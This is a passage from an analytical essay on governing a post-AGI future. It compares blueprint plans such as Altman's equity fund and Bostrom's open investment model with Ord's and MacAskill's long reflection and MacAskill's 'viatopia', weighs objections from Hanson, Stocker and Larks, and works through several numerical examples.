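Scholars of utopia have mostly given up on blueprints. The critic Tom Moylan praised a group of novels from the 1970s because they "reject utopia as blueprint while preserving it as dream", and many scholars have since treated blueprint and dream as opposites. Seeger thinks this is a mistake. His main example is *Another Now* (2020), a novel by Yanis Varoufakis, the economist and former Greek finance minister. In its alternative world, every employee has one vote on the firm's decisions and owns one share, which can't be sold. A tax on firms' revenues pays for a basic dividend. Varoufakis also endorses most of this outside the novel, so it is a blueprint by Seeger's definition. But one of his characters, Iris, rejects it, objecting that men still dominate and murder women there, and that people who live by markets still do things for one another only in return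 for something. Seeger calls such a work a "post-critical utopia" because its author offers a full programme and also points out its faults.

The detail makes the criticism possible. Varoufakis's plan taxes revenue, so a reader can ask what happens to a firm that has high revenue but makes no profit. Nobody could work out who loses from a goal as vague as "an economy that benefits everyone". Detail also helps people coordinate. An AI company might agree to give up a tenth of its shares if it knew that its rivals would do the same on the same day, and it could know that only from a fairly exact plan. Still, Varoufakis is a novelist arguing with himself, which shows only that a blueprint can invite criticism. A government that has staked its reputation on a plan may be less open to critics like Iris.

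Sen would say that people can compare policies without any picture of the ideal, just as they can tell which of two mountains is higher without knowing about Everest. This is right when the choice is between two finished states, but less helpful when each policy leads to others. MacAskill compares piecemeal reform to a hill-climbing algorithm, which always takes a step up. It may end on a small hill because reaching a higher one would require going down first. A rough blueprint would help reformers avoid this problem even if it were wrong about the ideal end state.

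Sand thinks utopias are worth studying even if nobody builds one. He adopts from utopian scholars the idea that an imagined society makes readers' own society seem strange, so they notice that things they took for granted, such as scarcity or the need to work, could be different. This is plausible, but he concedes that he adopts the idea rather uncritically, and he gives no measurements of whether readers change their minds.

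### Evidence from planned communities

Some people have built the societies they planned, on a small scale. The anthropologist Richard Sosis compared 200 nineteenth-century American communes in *Religion and Intragroup Cooperation* (2000). Twenty years after founding, 39% of the religious communes still existed, but only 6% of the secular ones did. If the risk of failure was constant, about 5% of the remaining religious communes and 13% of the remaining secular ones collapsed each year.

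Sosis and Eric Bressler looked for the reason in a 2003 study of 83 communes. They counted the sacrifices each commune demanded, such as giving up alcohol or limiting contact with outsiders. Religious communes that demanded more sacrifices lasted longer, but the number made no measurable difference in secular communes. They took this as support for the theory that demanding religious duties show who is committed, which helps members trust each other.

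New Harmony, Indiana, was home to a religious community and then a secular one. The Harmony Society, a group of German dissenters, built the town and sold it in 1825 to the Welsh industrialist Robert Owen, who wanted to found a rational community there. Owen's commune went through several constitutions and broke up in about two years. The Harmonists moved to Pennsylvania, and their society lasted a century in all, although they practised celibacy and only a handful were left at the end.

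This suggests that a good design does not hold people together by itself, because Owen and other secular founders had elaborate designs. But Sosis compared religious communes with secular ones, not blueprints with looser plans, and religious communes had detailed rules too. A commune's survival is also a poor measure of how well its members lived, as the Harmonists' dwindling numbers suggest. Communes had one more advantage over a post-AGI society, because their members could return to an ordinary country if the commune failed.

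### Altman's American Equity Fund

In his essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed one of the few post-AGI designs that include numbers. He expected AI to do more and more of people's work, so that wealth would come mainly from companies and land. His American Equity Fund would tax both. Each year, companies above a certain size would pay 2.5% of their market value in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5% of their land's value in cash. Every citizen over 18 would receive an equal part of the proceeds, in dollars and shares.

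Altman put American companies at about $50 trillion and private land at about $30 trillion, and assumed that both would double within ten years. He then took off 15%, because investors pay less for an asset that carries a new tax. With about 250 million adults, the yearly payment comes to

(100 + 60) trillion × 0.85 × 0.025 / 250 million ≈ $13,600,

which Altman gives as about $13,500. He expected it to buy much more than the same sum did in 2021, since AI would make most goods cheaper.

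The share tax would change company ownership slowly. If each year's transfer takes 2.5% from all existing shareholders, an original owner keeps 0.975ⁿ of her stake after n years, or about half after 27 years. Sanders's plan would take half for the public immediately. Altman wanted the tax rate to stay well below the companies' average growth so that investors would still have a reason to build them, and he suggested a constitutional amendment to limit how much Congress could change the rate. To stop people from selling their future payments for immediate cash, he proposed that courts refuse to enforce such contracts.

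In terms of the four features, this is a detailed plan with narrow coverage. It is meant to last, and the amendment would prevent ordinary majorities from changing part of it. It also depends on Altman's assumptions that, after AGI, an American government can still tax the most powerful companies in the world, their market value will still show where the wealth is, and the people entitled to a payment will be easy to count. The land tax is a useful hedge in case AI becomes a cheap commodity and the profits go to landowners. But the fund would do nothing for people outside the United States, even if AI replaced their work too.

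No American government has adopted the plan. Altman has since suggested other ideas, including "universal basic compute" in 2024, which would give everyone part of an AI model's computing capacity to use, sell or give away. That would protect people against a different error, since computing capacity might stay valuable even if company shares did not.

### Bostrom's Open Global Investment model

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom proposes that one or more companies build AGI while people and governments worldwide can buy their shares. The host government would set rules for responsible development, strengthen corporate governance, and make it harder for anyone, including itself, to seize what foreigners own. States could add international agreements where feasible. Bostrom compares the model with proposals for a secret national programme like the Manhattan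 Project, a shared laboratory like CERN, and an international consortium like Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites. He calls his model very imperfect but thinks it is more practical than the others if AGI comes soon, because the companies and stock markets already exist.

A made-up example shows how it would spread the gains. Suppose Malaysia, with about 34 million people, buys 1% of a $1 trillion AGI company for $10 billion. If the company grows to $100 trillion and issues no new shares, the stake is worth $1 trillion, or roughly $29,000 for each Malaysian. Malaysia would then have a reason to want the project to go well, and less reason to sabotage it or start a rival. But Malaysia would get this return only if it bought early, before the share price reflected the expected growth.

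The model assumes that property rights survive the arrival of superintelligence. The host country would have to keep honouring foreign shares even after the company became the most important thing in its territory, and the company's directors would have to keep control of its systems. People without savings would get nothing unless their governments invested on their behalf or taxed those who had invested.

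Bostrom's proposal is hardly a blueprint of a society by the four features. It specifies who may own and supervise the companies but says little about how people should live afterwards. It doesn't need to fix anything permanently, though its outcome could still be permanent if the first distribution of resources persists. People with more money could also buy more control, since shareholders vote by the share. Someone who bought no shares before AGI would have little influence on the company that built it, except through whatever government regulated it.

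### Benefits without a blueprint

The best-known hopeful accounts of life after AGI leave out most of what Altman and Bostrom try to specify in these two designs. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggests that powerful AI could compress fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five to ten. He discusses cures for most diseases, better mental health, faster growth in poor countries and stronger democracies, sometimes in considerable detail, but he is less specific about how the economy would work. He thinks the present economic system may stop making sense once AI can do nearly everything, and that a universal basic income might be part of the answer, but he leaves the rest to a wider discussion. His list of benefits doesn't show who would own the laboratories or who could overrule them. Forethought finds the same gap in what other AI company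 leaders have said.

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) begins where Amodei's essay stops, in a "solved world" where technology has matured, nobody needs to work, and machines are better than people at almost any task, including raising children. Bostrom asks what could still give life purpose there, and considers answers such as games, art, traditions and promises to other people. To reach this question, he assumes that politics has gone well. He describes no legislature, tax or route to the solved world, so a government could not use the book as a plan. But the book does help in evaluating other people's blueprints. For example, a planner who would pay every adult a generous dividend assumes that people can live well without being needed, and Bostrom examines that assumption over several hundred pages.

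## The long reflection: settling values before acting on them

A blueprint planner has to answer many questions before she can finish her plan, including whether people can live well without being needed. Supporters of the long reflection would leave such questions open, perhaps for centuries. They propose that humanity first make itself safe, then spend a very long time working out what is valuable, and only afterwards do anything it could not undo.

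### Ord's three stages

The philosopher Toby Ord made the long reflection the second of three stages in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk. The first stage is existential security, which he defines as a place where existential risk "is low and stays low". Staying low matters because, as the forum post *What is existential security* explains, even a very small yearly risk makes a catastrophe almost certain if it continues for long enough. If the risk each year is r, the chance of surviving n years is

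(1 − r)ⁿ.

The longer the reflection is meant to last, the lower the yearly risk to humanity's survival must be when it begins. At a yearly risk of one in a thousand, humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years and almost no chance of surviving ten thousand. A 90% chance of surviving ten thousand years would require a yearly risk of about one in 95,000.

In the second stage, people reflect on which future is best for humanity. The blog post *Reading List Preview* (2022) quotes Ord's account of the aim, which is to find a final answer. This could be the true answer, if moral questions have one, or else the answer that people would agree on after ideal reflection. If people still disagree after all the arguments have been made, Ord would look for the best compromise between the remaining views, possibly by dividing the galaxies among them. In the third stage, humanity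 acts on its conclusions.

Ord asks people to be confident in the broad shape of their aims before each bold and potentially irreversible step, not to finish the whole inquiry before they do anything. They could therefore take some steps much earlier than others.

He writes about humanity as if it were a single agent, which leaves open who would do the reflecting. He compares the period to the Renaissance, which gave its name to an age although most people alive then had no part in it. *Reading List Preview* raises the worry that the reflection would exclude people. Those who had spent centuries reflecting might decide that anyone who still disagreed had not reflected enough, and lose sympathy with them. Someone who lives by a religious tradition and sees no need to re-examine it could find that others had decided humanity's future without her.

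### MacAskill's versions

MacAskill had described the idea two years before Ord's book, in the 80,000 Hours interview *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). He imagined perhaps ten billion people, with far more intelligence and technology than we have, debating what is valuable for 10,000 years. He compared this to thinking for a while before choosing a career. If humanity lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is the same share of its future as 48 minutes is of an 80,000-hour career.

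He wanted people to commit in advance only to improvements that look good on almost any moral view, such as greater intelligence, better factual knowledge and more empathy. He accepted that they might still disagree at the end. In that case, one part of civilisation could devote itself to art and human flourishing while another pursued pure bliss.

By September 2018, when the Future of Life Institute interviewed him for *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill* (2018), MacAskill was suggesting a longer period, of perhaps a million years. He also proposed that AI systems do moral philosophy, offer people arguments and perhaps create new experiences for them to learn from, while people make the judgements or hand them over only gradually. Although he is sympathetic to the view that moral questions have true answers, he thought it would be reckless to tell a superintelligent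 system to work out what is right and then do it, which is close to what Yudkowsky had wanted in 1998.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill relies less on debate and more on social experiment. He describes a stable world, safe from catastrophe, in which many different cultures coexist and people can move between them fairly freely. Where people choose to move would give some evidence about which societies are better to live in. He calls this a morally exploratory world, and thinks it would be worth spending many centuries in it before anyone settles other star systems.

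### What would wait, and for how long

Supporters of the long reflection would above all postpone settling other star systems, because settlers would take their values with them and would be hard to call back. Ord's examples of irreversible steps also include genetically improving human biology and letting people adopt a wide variety of new bodies. MacAskill would add handing moral decisions to machines.

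Much of ordinary life could go on during the reflection. People could cure diseases, hold elections and end poverty, which MacAskill hopes they would do on the way to the reflection. A government could pay its citizens a dividend from an AI wealth fund, because a later assembly could change the amount, but it could not give each citizen permanent title to a share of the galaxy. MacAskill considered a similar division, in which ten billion people each receive an equal part of the universe and then trade. He expected a fairly good result, but feared that many owners would miss the correct moral view, if there is one.

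Proposals for how long the period should last differ by a factor of several thousand. *Long reflection*, an entry on the effective altruist discussion site EA Forum, lists suggestions of centuries or more from Ord, perhaps tens of thousands of years from Greaves and colleagues, and thousands or millions of years from the writer Wei Dai. Ord's figure is a guess about how much time would be worth spending, and he does not claim to know how long the work would take. If people reached good answers in fifty years, he would have no reason to prolong the period.

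### The argument for waiting

The case for a long reflection has four premises:

1. People today are probably making serious moral mistakes without noticing them.
2. Some of the choices ahead, such as how to settle space, could make those mistakes permanent.
3. People with enough time to reflect would correct at least some of the mistakes.
4. Waiting costs little compared with the length of the future.

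MacAskill supports the first premise with examples from the history of philosophy. Aristotle thought hard about ethics all his life and still defended slavery. Immanuel Kant, an early advocate of international cooperation, ranked the races by moral worth and thought women had no place in civil society. Both were more able and careful than most people, and both were confident, so our own confidence is poor evidence that we have done better. The examples support the premise well, but they don't show that anyone needs to stop and reflect. Reformers abolished slavery and won votes for women during wars, elections and rapid economic growth.

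The choice between moral theories could also matter more as technology advances. In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, MacAskill gives the example of two theories, one on which we should give people what they want and another on which we should make them feel good. People mostly want what makes them feel good, so a government today could follow either theory without much difference. A civilisation that could rearrange whole galaxies might act very differently depending on which theory it followed.

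The third premise is the hardest to support with evidence, because nobody has tried reflection on this scale and people might keep disagreeing.

Ord estimates that the expansion of the universe puts about one part in five billion of humanity's potential out of reach each year, so waiting even a million years would lose only about 0.02%. That estimate is for humanity as a whole, over all time, while Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, asks about the people who would live through the wait. Ten thousand years is about 500 generations, and he doubts that so many would give up their own interests for descendants further from them than we are from the builders of the pyramids. He quotes the nineteenth-century Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who asked whether people alive today should be caryatids, holding up a floor for others to dance on. The strength of this objection depends on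 what has to wait. Most people would lose almost nothing under a ban on starships, but they could die sooner under a ban on changing human biology if it stopped researchers from slowing ageing.

### Hanson: a pause would need a world government

In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, Hanson (2021) argues that irreversible change is much more common than Ord and MacAskill suppose. When many people make similar small choices at around the same time, those choices add up within a few decades to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. For example, nobody decided that cities should depend on cars, but a city that has built suburbs for fifty years can't easily go back. To prevent such changes for centuries, some authority would have to supervise ordinary choices everywhere. Hanson thinks this would take much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear wars or pandemics,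 and that it would deserve to be called "world government".

Supporters can reply that only changes that are irreversible in principle need to wait. Building suburbs would not have to, since a city could tear them down if it wanted to badly enough. But with enough money and cooperation, people could reverse almost anything short of extinction, so this rule might not forbid even the settlement of space. If the rule takes the cost of reversal into account, Hanson's problem returns, because changes like building suburbs might have to wait too.

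It would be better to name the few steps that should wait and ask how hard each would be to police. A ship that could carry settlers to another star would need so much energy that inspectors would probably notice the preparations, but changes to human biology could be made in any well-equipped clinic. A ban on starships might need only a treaty and an inspectorate, while a ban on redesigning people would need something much closer to what Hanson fears. Ord shares some of that fear. In a passage Hanson quotes, he guesses that a bare minimum of binding international rules would be a better way to reach existential security than a single world state, which could become totalitarian or make bad values permanent. But he is writing about the first stage, and the second would need more rules if he also wants new kinds of human body to wait.

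Hanson also worries that the pause would never end. People who grew up in a static world of moral debate would come to think of it as normal and even ideal, and if ending it took a strong consensus, a small group could prevent that forever. Whoever writes the voting rule has to choose between risking a pause that never ends and risking one that ends too soon. If ending the pause requires a three-quarters vote, just over a quarter of voters can keep it going indefinitely. If it instead lapses every fifty years unless three-quarters vote to renew it, just over a quarter can end it before anyone is ready.

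Some defenders answer that even a permanent pause would be better than the likely alternatives, such as extinction or competition between copied minds that eliminates everything unprofitable. A safe world of ten billion people debating ethics does sound better than either. But this answer should not reassure longtermists much, because they want a reflection in order to make good use of a vast future. By Bostrom's definition, a pause that never ended would itself be an existential catastrophe, since it would permanently destroy most of humanity's potential. Longtermists would also have to compare the pause with everything that might happen without it, including good outcomes.

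### Stocker: the sequence problem

Ord's plan requires humanity to become safe before it reflects, without making the decisions it wants to reflect on. Stocker thinks this is impossible. He argues that removing the risk of nuclear war would require radically different political structures, perhaps a global government or one power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. But whether to have a world government is the kind of question the long reflection is meant to settle, so people would have to decide it before the reflection could begin.

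He finds the same problem elsewhere in the proposal. MacAskill hopes that people with enhanced minds would take part, but the participants would have to decide whether people should enhance themselves. Life extension might make a long wait bearable, since those who began the reflection could live to see its results, but living for thousands of years might change people irreversibly. The process planner's wealth fund has a small version of the problem, since the government has to buy the shares before the assembly can decide who should own them.

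The small version also shows that the problem is less serious when decisions can be reversed. An assembly that disagrees with the purchase can sell the shares. A government that has to act before it has reflected can choose the means that is easiest to undo, such as a treaty that expires after twenty years instead of a permanent world state. Stocker accepts that the question is whether later generations could reverse the early decisions. He thinks they might repair environmental damage, but doubts that they could undo human enhancement or some political reforms.

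AI is the hardest case. If AGI arrives within a few years, as Lifland and colleagues expect, developers will have to give powerful systems some values long before anyone has achieved existential security. They could try to build systems that accept correction, but they would still be choosing first and reflecting afterwards. One could conclude more broadly from such cases, in a view recorded on the EA Forum, that reducing existential risk and keeping moral options open conflict throughout, so it may make no sense to divide the future into a stage for each. This seems right. Ord's order is still useful as a rule of thumb that planners should choose the less permanent of two ways to become safe, but it no longer describes a sequence of periods in history.

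### Who breaks the pause first

Stocker adds that each party could gain by ending the pause before the others. If the first group to reach the galaxy gets most of it, a selfish group will leave early. Other groups know this, so they have less reason to wait. He concludes that everyone would know there was no chance of completing the reflection.

Whether Stocker is right depends partly on how much a bloc gains by launching alone. Suppose two blocs each choose whether to wait or to launch settlers. If both wait, each gets a payoff of 10. If both launch, each gets 4. A bloc that waits while the other launches gets nothing. If launching alone yields 12, each bloc does better by launching whatever the other does, and the pause collapses as he predicts. But launching alone might yield only 8, because a bloc that leaves early never learns what it should have done with the galaxy. Each bloc then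 does better by waiting if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will wait too.

Even this more hopeful version demands a lot of trust. With ten blocs that decide independently, and the same payoffs if any one of them launches, each would have to be about 96% sure of every other bloc's restraint. They would face the choice again every year for centuries. A treaty with penalties would help by making an early launch less attractive. Stocker expects that only authoritarian institutions could impose the penalties. That overstates the problem, since states have inspected one another's missiles without a common government. But their treaties have lasted decades at most, and the United States and Russia abandoned one of the most important, on intermediate-range missiles, in 2019.

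MacAskill was not optimistic either. He told the Future of Life Institute that such a well-organised process was very unlikely, though it would be very promising if the leaders of the United States, China and Russia all supported one. He cited the eradication of smallpox as an example of what countries can achieve together, but it is a weak precedent for a pause because no country stood to gain by keeping smallpox while the others got rid of it.

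### Whether AI could make the reflection short

A pause of a few days would avoid most of these difficulties, and Stocker considers this the best reply to his own argument. He takes his figures from the simulation argument, which concerns whether we live in a computer simulation. All human thought so far amounts to roughly 10³⁶ operations, and a planet-sized computer could perform about 10⁴² per second, so it could repeat all of that thought in a millionth of a second. The newer literature has also moved towards AI. *Long Reflection Reading List* (2024) treats the long reflection as closely related to the governance of artificial superintelligence.

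Stocker answers that people would first have to build the computer, and could do something irreversible before finishing it. He also says that a reflection of a few days would not be the long reflection that Ord describes. That second point is only about the name, and Ord would presumably welcome good answers sooner.

How much time AI could save depends on what people still have to do themselves. Suppose a reflection without AI would take a thousand years, and people would spend a tenth of it hearing arguments, living with the conclusions and changing their minds. Even if AI did the rest instantly, the reflection would still take a hundred years. It could be shorter only if people let machines do some of the judging, which MacAskill would allow only gradually.

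Speed is also of limited use if nobody can check the results. A mathematician can verify a proof that she could never have found. MacAskill told Wiblin and Harris that people who make moral mistakes get no such feedback from the world, and can discover the mistakes only by reflecting further. Even if a machine quickly produced a thousand years' worth of moral philosophy, its readers would still have to decide whether to believe it. Still, a pause of a century would be much easier to plan for than one of a million years, and rivals would have fewer chances to break it.

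### Larks: reasoning without competition

Stocker doubts that philosophers think better when nothing disturbs them. The Greek historian Thucydides wanted his history to last for all time, but he could not have written it without the war he lived through. The participants in a long reflection would also be influenced by their own interests. If Aristotle defended slavery because his society depended on it, they might defend whatever their own society depended on, which could include the mistreatment of conscious AI systems.

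Larks, a writer on the EA Forum, develops this into a separate objection. An army with false beliefs loses battles, and a firm with false beliefs loses money. If the long reflection removed these pressures, ideas would more often spread because they were fun to believe, made their holders look good or shamed anyone who doubted them. Larks thinks this already happens more in universities than in businesses. Without economic growth, one group could gain only at another's expense, and people would use moral arguments to fight over resources. Larks's historical example is Japan, which restricted foreign contact from the 1630s to the 1850s and, as far as Larks knows, made no great advance as a result. But the Japanese mathematician Seki Takakazu worked out determinants in 1683, ten years before Leibniz did in Germany, and one country's record is weak evidence about moral insight.

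Whether growth would have to stop, as the objection assumes, depends on how long the reflection lasts. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts of power, and the Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. If energy use grew by 2% a year, it would reach the Sun's entire output after about 1,500 years. Growth could continue through a reflection of a few centuries without anyone leaving the solar system, though people would have to decide how much of the solar system they were willing to take apart. It could not continue at that rate through MacAskill's 10,000 years, so Larks's objection is much stronger against that version than against the shortest reflection Ord suggests.

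Competition is also an unreliable guide to ethics because it rewards beliefs that help people win. Slave plantations, for example, made large profits for their owners. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill similarly denies that faster economic or population growth makes a society morally better. Larks's better argument is that practical work trains people to follow evidence and accept that they were wrong, and that these habits also help in moral philosophy. Ord hopes to encourage such habits directly. He writes in *The Precipice* that the more people encourage rigorous debate, the more an idea's truth helps it spread. MacAskill would discourage lying and brainwashing, especially by people in power. Larks replies that honest researchers can also go wrong, for instance by rerunning an analysis until it gives the result they expected.

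Migration could supply some of the missing pressure, because a society that treats its members badly would lose them. Larks finds two faults in using migration to judge societies. A pleasant society might depend on others, for example by raising few children and relying on immigrants from a country that raises many. The test also conflicts with another part of MacAskill's plan, in which international rules might limit each country's population so that none could dominate the rest. Once the most attractive country was full, people could no longer show that they preferred it by moving there.

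Larks recommends that people reflect while the economy grows and settlers spread through space, so that they can keep correcting their views against reality. This is sensible for growth, which people can slow down or redirect if they learn they were wrong, but less so for settlement. Settlers who left early would keep spreading the values they left with, and news of anything people on Earth learned later would have to catch up with them.

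## Viatopia: aiming for a good intermediate state

MacAskill's newer proposal allows a society to reflect well without first stopping everything else. In his January 2026 essay for Forethought, he argues that people should aim for a viatopia, a stage at which society is "on track for a near-best future" even if nobody yet knows what that future is. The name means "by way of this place". He compares humanity to adventurers lost in the wilderness who don't know where they should end up but know they would see more from higher ground. The idea had already appeared in his 2025 series *Better Futures*, where, according to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, it was a temporary state in which society can guide itself towards a near-best future.

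The long reflection is one possible viatopia. Ord's plan specifies that people would reflect in safety before taking bold steps, whereas a viatopia only has to have good enough prospects. A society whose members kept trading, inventing and arguing could qualify without declaring a pause. MacAskill also drops the requirement that the period be long. He expects superintelligence to do so much thinking that the reflection might take little calendar time. That would answer Stocker's complaint about 500 generations waiting for the benefit of others.

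### Between utopianism and protopianism

MacAskill presents viatopia as an alternative to utopianism and protopianism. He rejects utopianism because it has gone wrong before, and he gave 80,000 Hours an example of how it could do so again. Someone convinced of classical utilitarianism might build an AI to pursue that theory and give the AI control, which would make any error in the theory permanent.

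In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, an essay for Google DeepMind's in-house institute, Cave (2026) draws lessons from the turmoil of the twentieth century but still argues that people need visions of utopia, because averting apocalypse is not enough. He calls his position a pragmatic utopianism of humility and hope, and asks how AGI could help establish the conditions for human flourishing. MacAskill is also looking for conditions, so his viatopia and Cave's utopianism may differ less than their names suggest.

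Kelly coined "protopia" for a state that is a little better today than it was yesterday, and took the first syllable from "progress" and "process". He expects each improvement to bring new problems, so a protopia never reaches a final state. MacAskill uses "protopianism" more loosely, for a policy much like Popper's piecemeal engineering.

MacAskill's main example of the difference between protopianism and viatopianism is how fast to develop AI. A protopian might want the cures AI could bring as soon as possible, while a viatopian would accept waiting longer for them in return for a lower risk of permanent dictatorship. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, objected that an AI that might soon kill everyone is an urgent problem too. MacAskill replied that such a risk is harder to evaluate, and that protopianism gives no way to judge one problem much more important than another. The second claim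 is too strong, because governments with no picture of the future they are aiming for already rank problems by how many people they are likely to kill. But they tend to miss losses that hurt nobody yet, such as a distribution of ownership that will soon be impossible to change.

Simon, commenting on a copy of the essay for Forethought, asked when the two approaches would recommend different actions. The ban on settling other star systems is a clearer case than speed, since no present problem calls for such a ban. Another commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, proposed using several approaches at once. Small societies would try their own visions of a good life, a dedicated budget would go to the most pressing problems, and viatopia would serve as a shared culture. He thought the shared culture would be the hard part, because common values usually come from history rather than design.

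Tristan Katz raised a different objection to the essay, arguing that if the transition is as dangerous as MacAskill believes, the priority is to delay it, and anyone who describes a good outcome should say so. In the February interview, MacAskill said he was keen to slow down or even pause once AI is automating AI research, when progress may be fastest and most dangerous. He opposed halting training now because companies behind the leaders would catch up while everyone stockpiled chips.

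### Societal primary goods

The philosopher John Rawls needed a way to compare people's shares in society without ruling on what makes a life good. He used what he called primary goods, which rational people want whatever else they want. Health and freedom of thought are examples. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill applies the idea to whole societies and suggests these "societal primary goods":

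- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
- the ability to coordinate, so as to avoid war and other competition that destroys more than it gains
- the ability to benefit from trade
- a very low risk of catastrophe

Almost any society would find these useful, including one with terrible aims. A dictatorship that meant to spread across the galaxy would want all five. MacAskill therefore adds conditions that would help a society choose its aims well:

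- keeping a wide variety of futures possible
- helping people become able and willing to reflect on their values
- organising collective deliberation so that better arguments win over time
- making decisions in ways that give people as much as possible of what they value
- making these arrangements stable enough to last

He calls the list provisional. David Mathers, another commenter, noticed that it didn't mention concentration of power or wealth. The following month MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he strongly favours spreading power widely, and that many people who worry about existential risk want the opposite. They reason that the world is safer with fewer actors if any one of them could build a dangerous superintelligence or a bioweapon. MacAskill thinks a single ruler would probably have the wrong values, even after reflection. People who rise to the top of authoritarian states, as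 Stalin and Mao did, are much worse than people picked at random, and a ruler with total power rarely hears that he is wrong.

Mathers also asked why people who are bad at describing utopia would be better at describing viatopia. MacAskill has a good answer for some items on the lists, such as a low risk of catastrophe. Nearly every moral view favours that, and people can recognise many of the dangers without knowing what an ideal society looks like. His answer is weaker for deliberation. Wei Dai, who had earlier suggested a long reflection of thousands or millions of years, commented that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. He thought a solution would need a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy that was convincing enough for everyone to accept.

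### The formal definition

Wiblin asked whether viatopia was vacuous, since it recommends getting to a place from which good places are easy to reach. MacAskill answered that he meant it as a framework for organising people's thinking. A footnote to the essay gives a stricter definition that rules out some societies.

Let V be the value of an outcome, on a scale where 1 is a best feasible outcome and 0 is a future with nothing of value in it. Very bad futures have negative values. A society S is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome:

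E[V | S] ≥ 0.5

A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, based on the probabilities a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign today. The chance of anything better is one in ten thousand, so the standard does not depend on extreme luck. In the interview, MacAskill described a near-best future as one at least 90% as good as the future that people could have, which means a V of roughly 0.9 or more.

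An outcome here is the whole history of a society, so people who think a future can't be excellent if a dictator seized power to create it can give that history a low value, however happy its later citizens are. For people who deny that value can be measured in numbers of this kind, MacAskill alternatively defines a viatopia as a state with a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one.

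The percentile makes the standard depend on how good the world's prospects are now. If the chance of a truly excellent future were below one in ten thousand, the 99.99th percentile could be a mediocre future, and a society with half that value would count as a viatopia. A planner that pessimistic would need a different benchmark.

### Three test societies

Three imaginary societies show where the formal definition and the ordinary one come apart.

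| Society | Prospects | Expected value | At least 0.5? | Chance of a near-best future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% chance of 0.95, 40% chance of 0.05 | 0.59 | Yes | 60% |
| Y | Fixed forever at 0.55 | 0.55 | Yes | 0% |
| Z | Every option open; 30% chance of 0.95, 70% chance of 0.1 | 0.355 | No | 30% |

X passes because its expected value is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59, although it has a 40% chance of losing nearly everything. It would probably fail the version without numbers, since 60% is not a very high probability.

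Y could be a fair and comfortable world whose founders have set an AGI to enforce its constitution permanently. It passes the footnote's numerical test even though it has no options left. MacAskill introduces the footnote as a more precise statement of the ordinary definition, but that definition excludes Y on two grounds, because Y is not on the way to anything and will never come near the best future. This matters for the dispute about blueprints because Y is what a blueprint planner hopes to build, and the numerical test alone would count a good enough end state as a viatopia.

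The people of Z can still choose any future, but the observer expects them to choose badly, perhaps because their factions are too hostile to deliberate. Their chance of the good outcome is 30%, so Z fails despite its open options. Z would pass if a reform raised that chance to about 47%, and it would overtake Y at about 53%.

In the formal definition, then, optionality counts only so far as it leads to better outcomes. If it usually does, MacAskill has reason to put it on his list. People who value free choice for its own sake can still include it in V by giving a lower value to any history in which people lose the power to choose. That might lower Y from 0.55 to 0.45, and Y would no longer meet the definition. But a locked society that was pleasant enough in other ways would still meet it.

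MacAskill could reconcile the definitions by also requiring at least a 50% chance of a near-best future. Only X would meet this requirement. The formal definition would then fit the phrase "on track", but X would not necessarily be the best of the three to live in or to aim for. A cautious planner might prefer Y because X carries a 40% chance of an almost worthless future.

One reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that a society that had reached viatopia might use its freedom to adopt a grand vision that was really a narrow end state, and be unable to see the mistake. The reader suggested a viatopia "all the way down", in which people never treat an answer as final. The formal definition permits this, because a history of endless revision can score as highly as any other, although the word "intermediate" fits it less well.

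### How much a viatopia has to settle in advance

MacAskill wants viatopian structures that people cannot easily overturn, so somebody has to choose the structures and protect them from later removal. In the interview he listed the questions this raises: how widely to share power, whether AI systems and future generations should have some of it, when society should make its biggest decisions, and whether to make them by voting or through auctions and markets. He wanted to emphasise the questions more than his answers, which keep changing. But a society can't begin to govern itself without some answers. A process planner who leaves the AI wealth fund to a future assembly must first decide whether AI systems can vote in its elections, and whether a citizen with a thousand copies has one vote or a thousand, because these rules determine who sits in the assembly.

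A viatopia therefore needs a blueprint for its decision procedures, even if it needs none for the rest of life. Wiblin pointed out that planners want to lock in an open-ended process, which is easier if lock-in is easy, without locking in any outcome, which is easier if lock-in is hard. MacAskill agreed that this was a tension. He uses the term "lock-out" for deliberately locking in something that keeps choices open, and his example for the future is a rule against settling other star systems before 2100. He thinks it reasonably likely that the first settlers would gain a permanent advantage, and that humanity is not yet ready to decide how to govern or divide space. The rule is itself a large decision, but unlike Ord's long reflection, it has an end date.

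His historical example is the United States Constitution. A few dozen delegates debated for months in 1787 and agreed mainly on procedures, which left later generations free to argue and experiment. The Constitution also fixed some outcomes. It stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and protected that clause from amendment until then. It still guarantees every state equal votes in the Senate unless that state consents to lose them. The delegates needed such bargains to reach agreement, and governments negotiating a viatopia would probably need some too.

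It also matters who does the negotiating. MacAskill has explored a project in which a coalition of mostly democratic countries would build superintelligence together, and he finds it much less worrying than a project run by the United States alone. Any one democracy might become authoritarian during the transition. If each of five members had a 20% chance of doing so, and the chances were independent, the chance that all five would become authoritarian would be 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. The real figure would be higher, because the same technology would tempt every government at once. Still, each member would have a reason to insist that the AI refuse to help with a coup in any of the others. Wiblin reported that critics had called the plan dystopian, since the coalition would have to get rid of its competitors. MacAskill conceded that there was a "huge tension" and was unsure whether the coalition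 would be better than private development under regulation.

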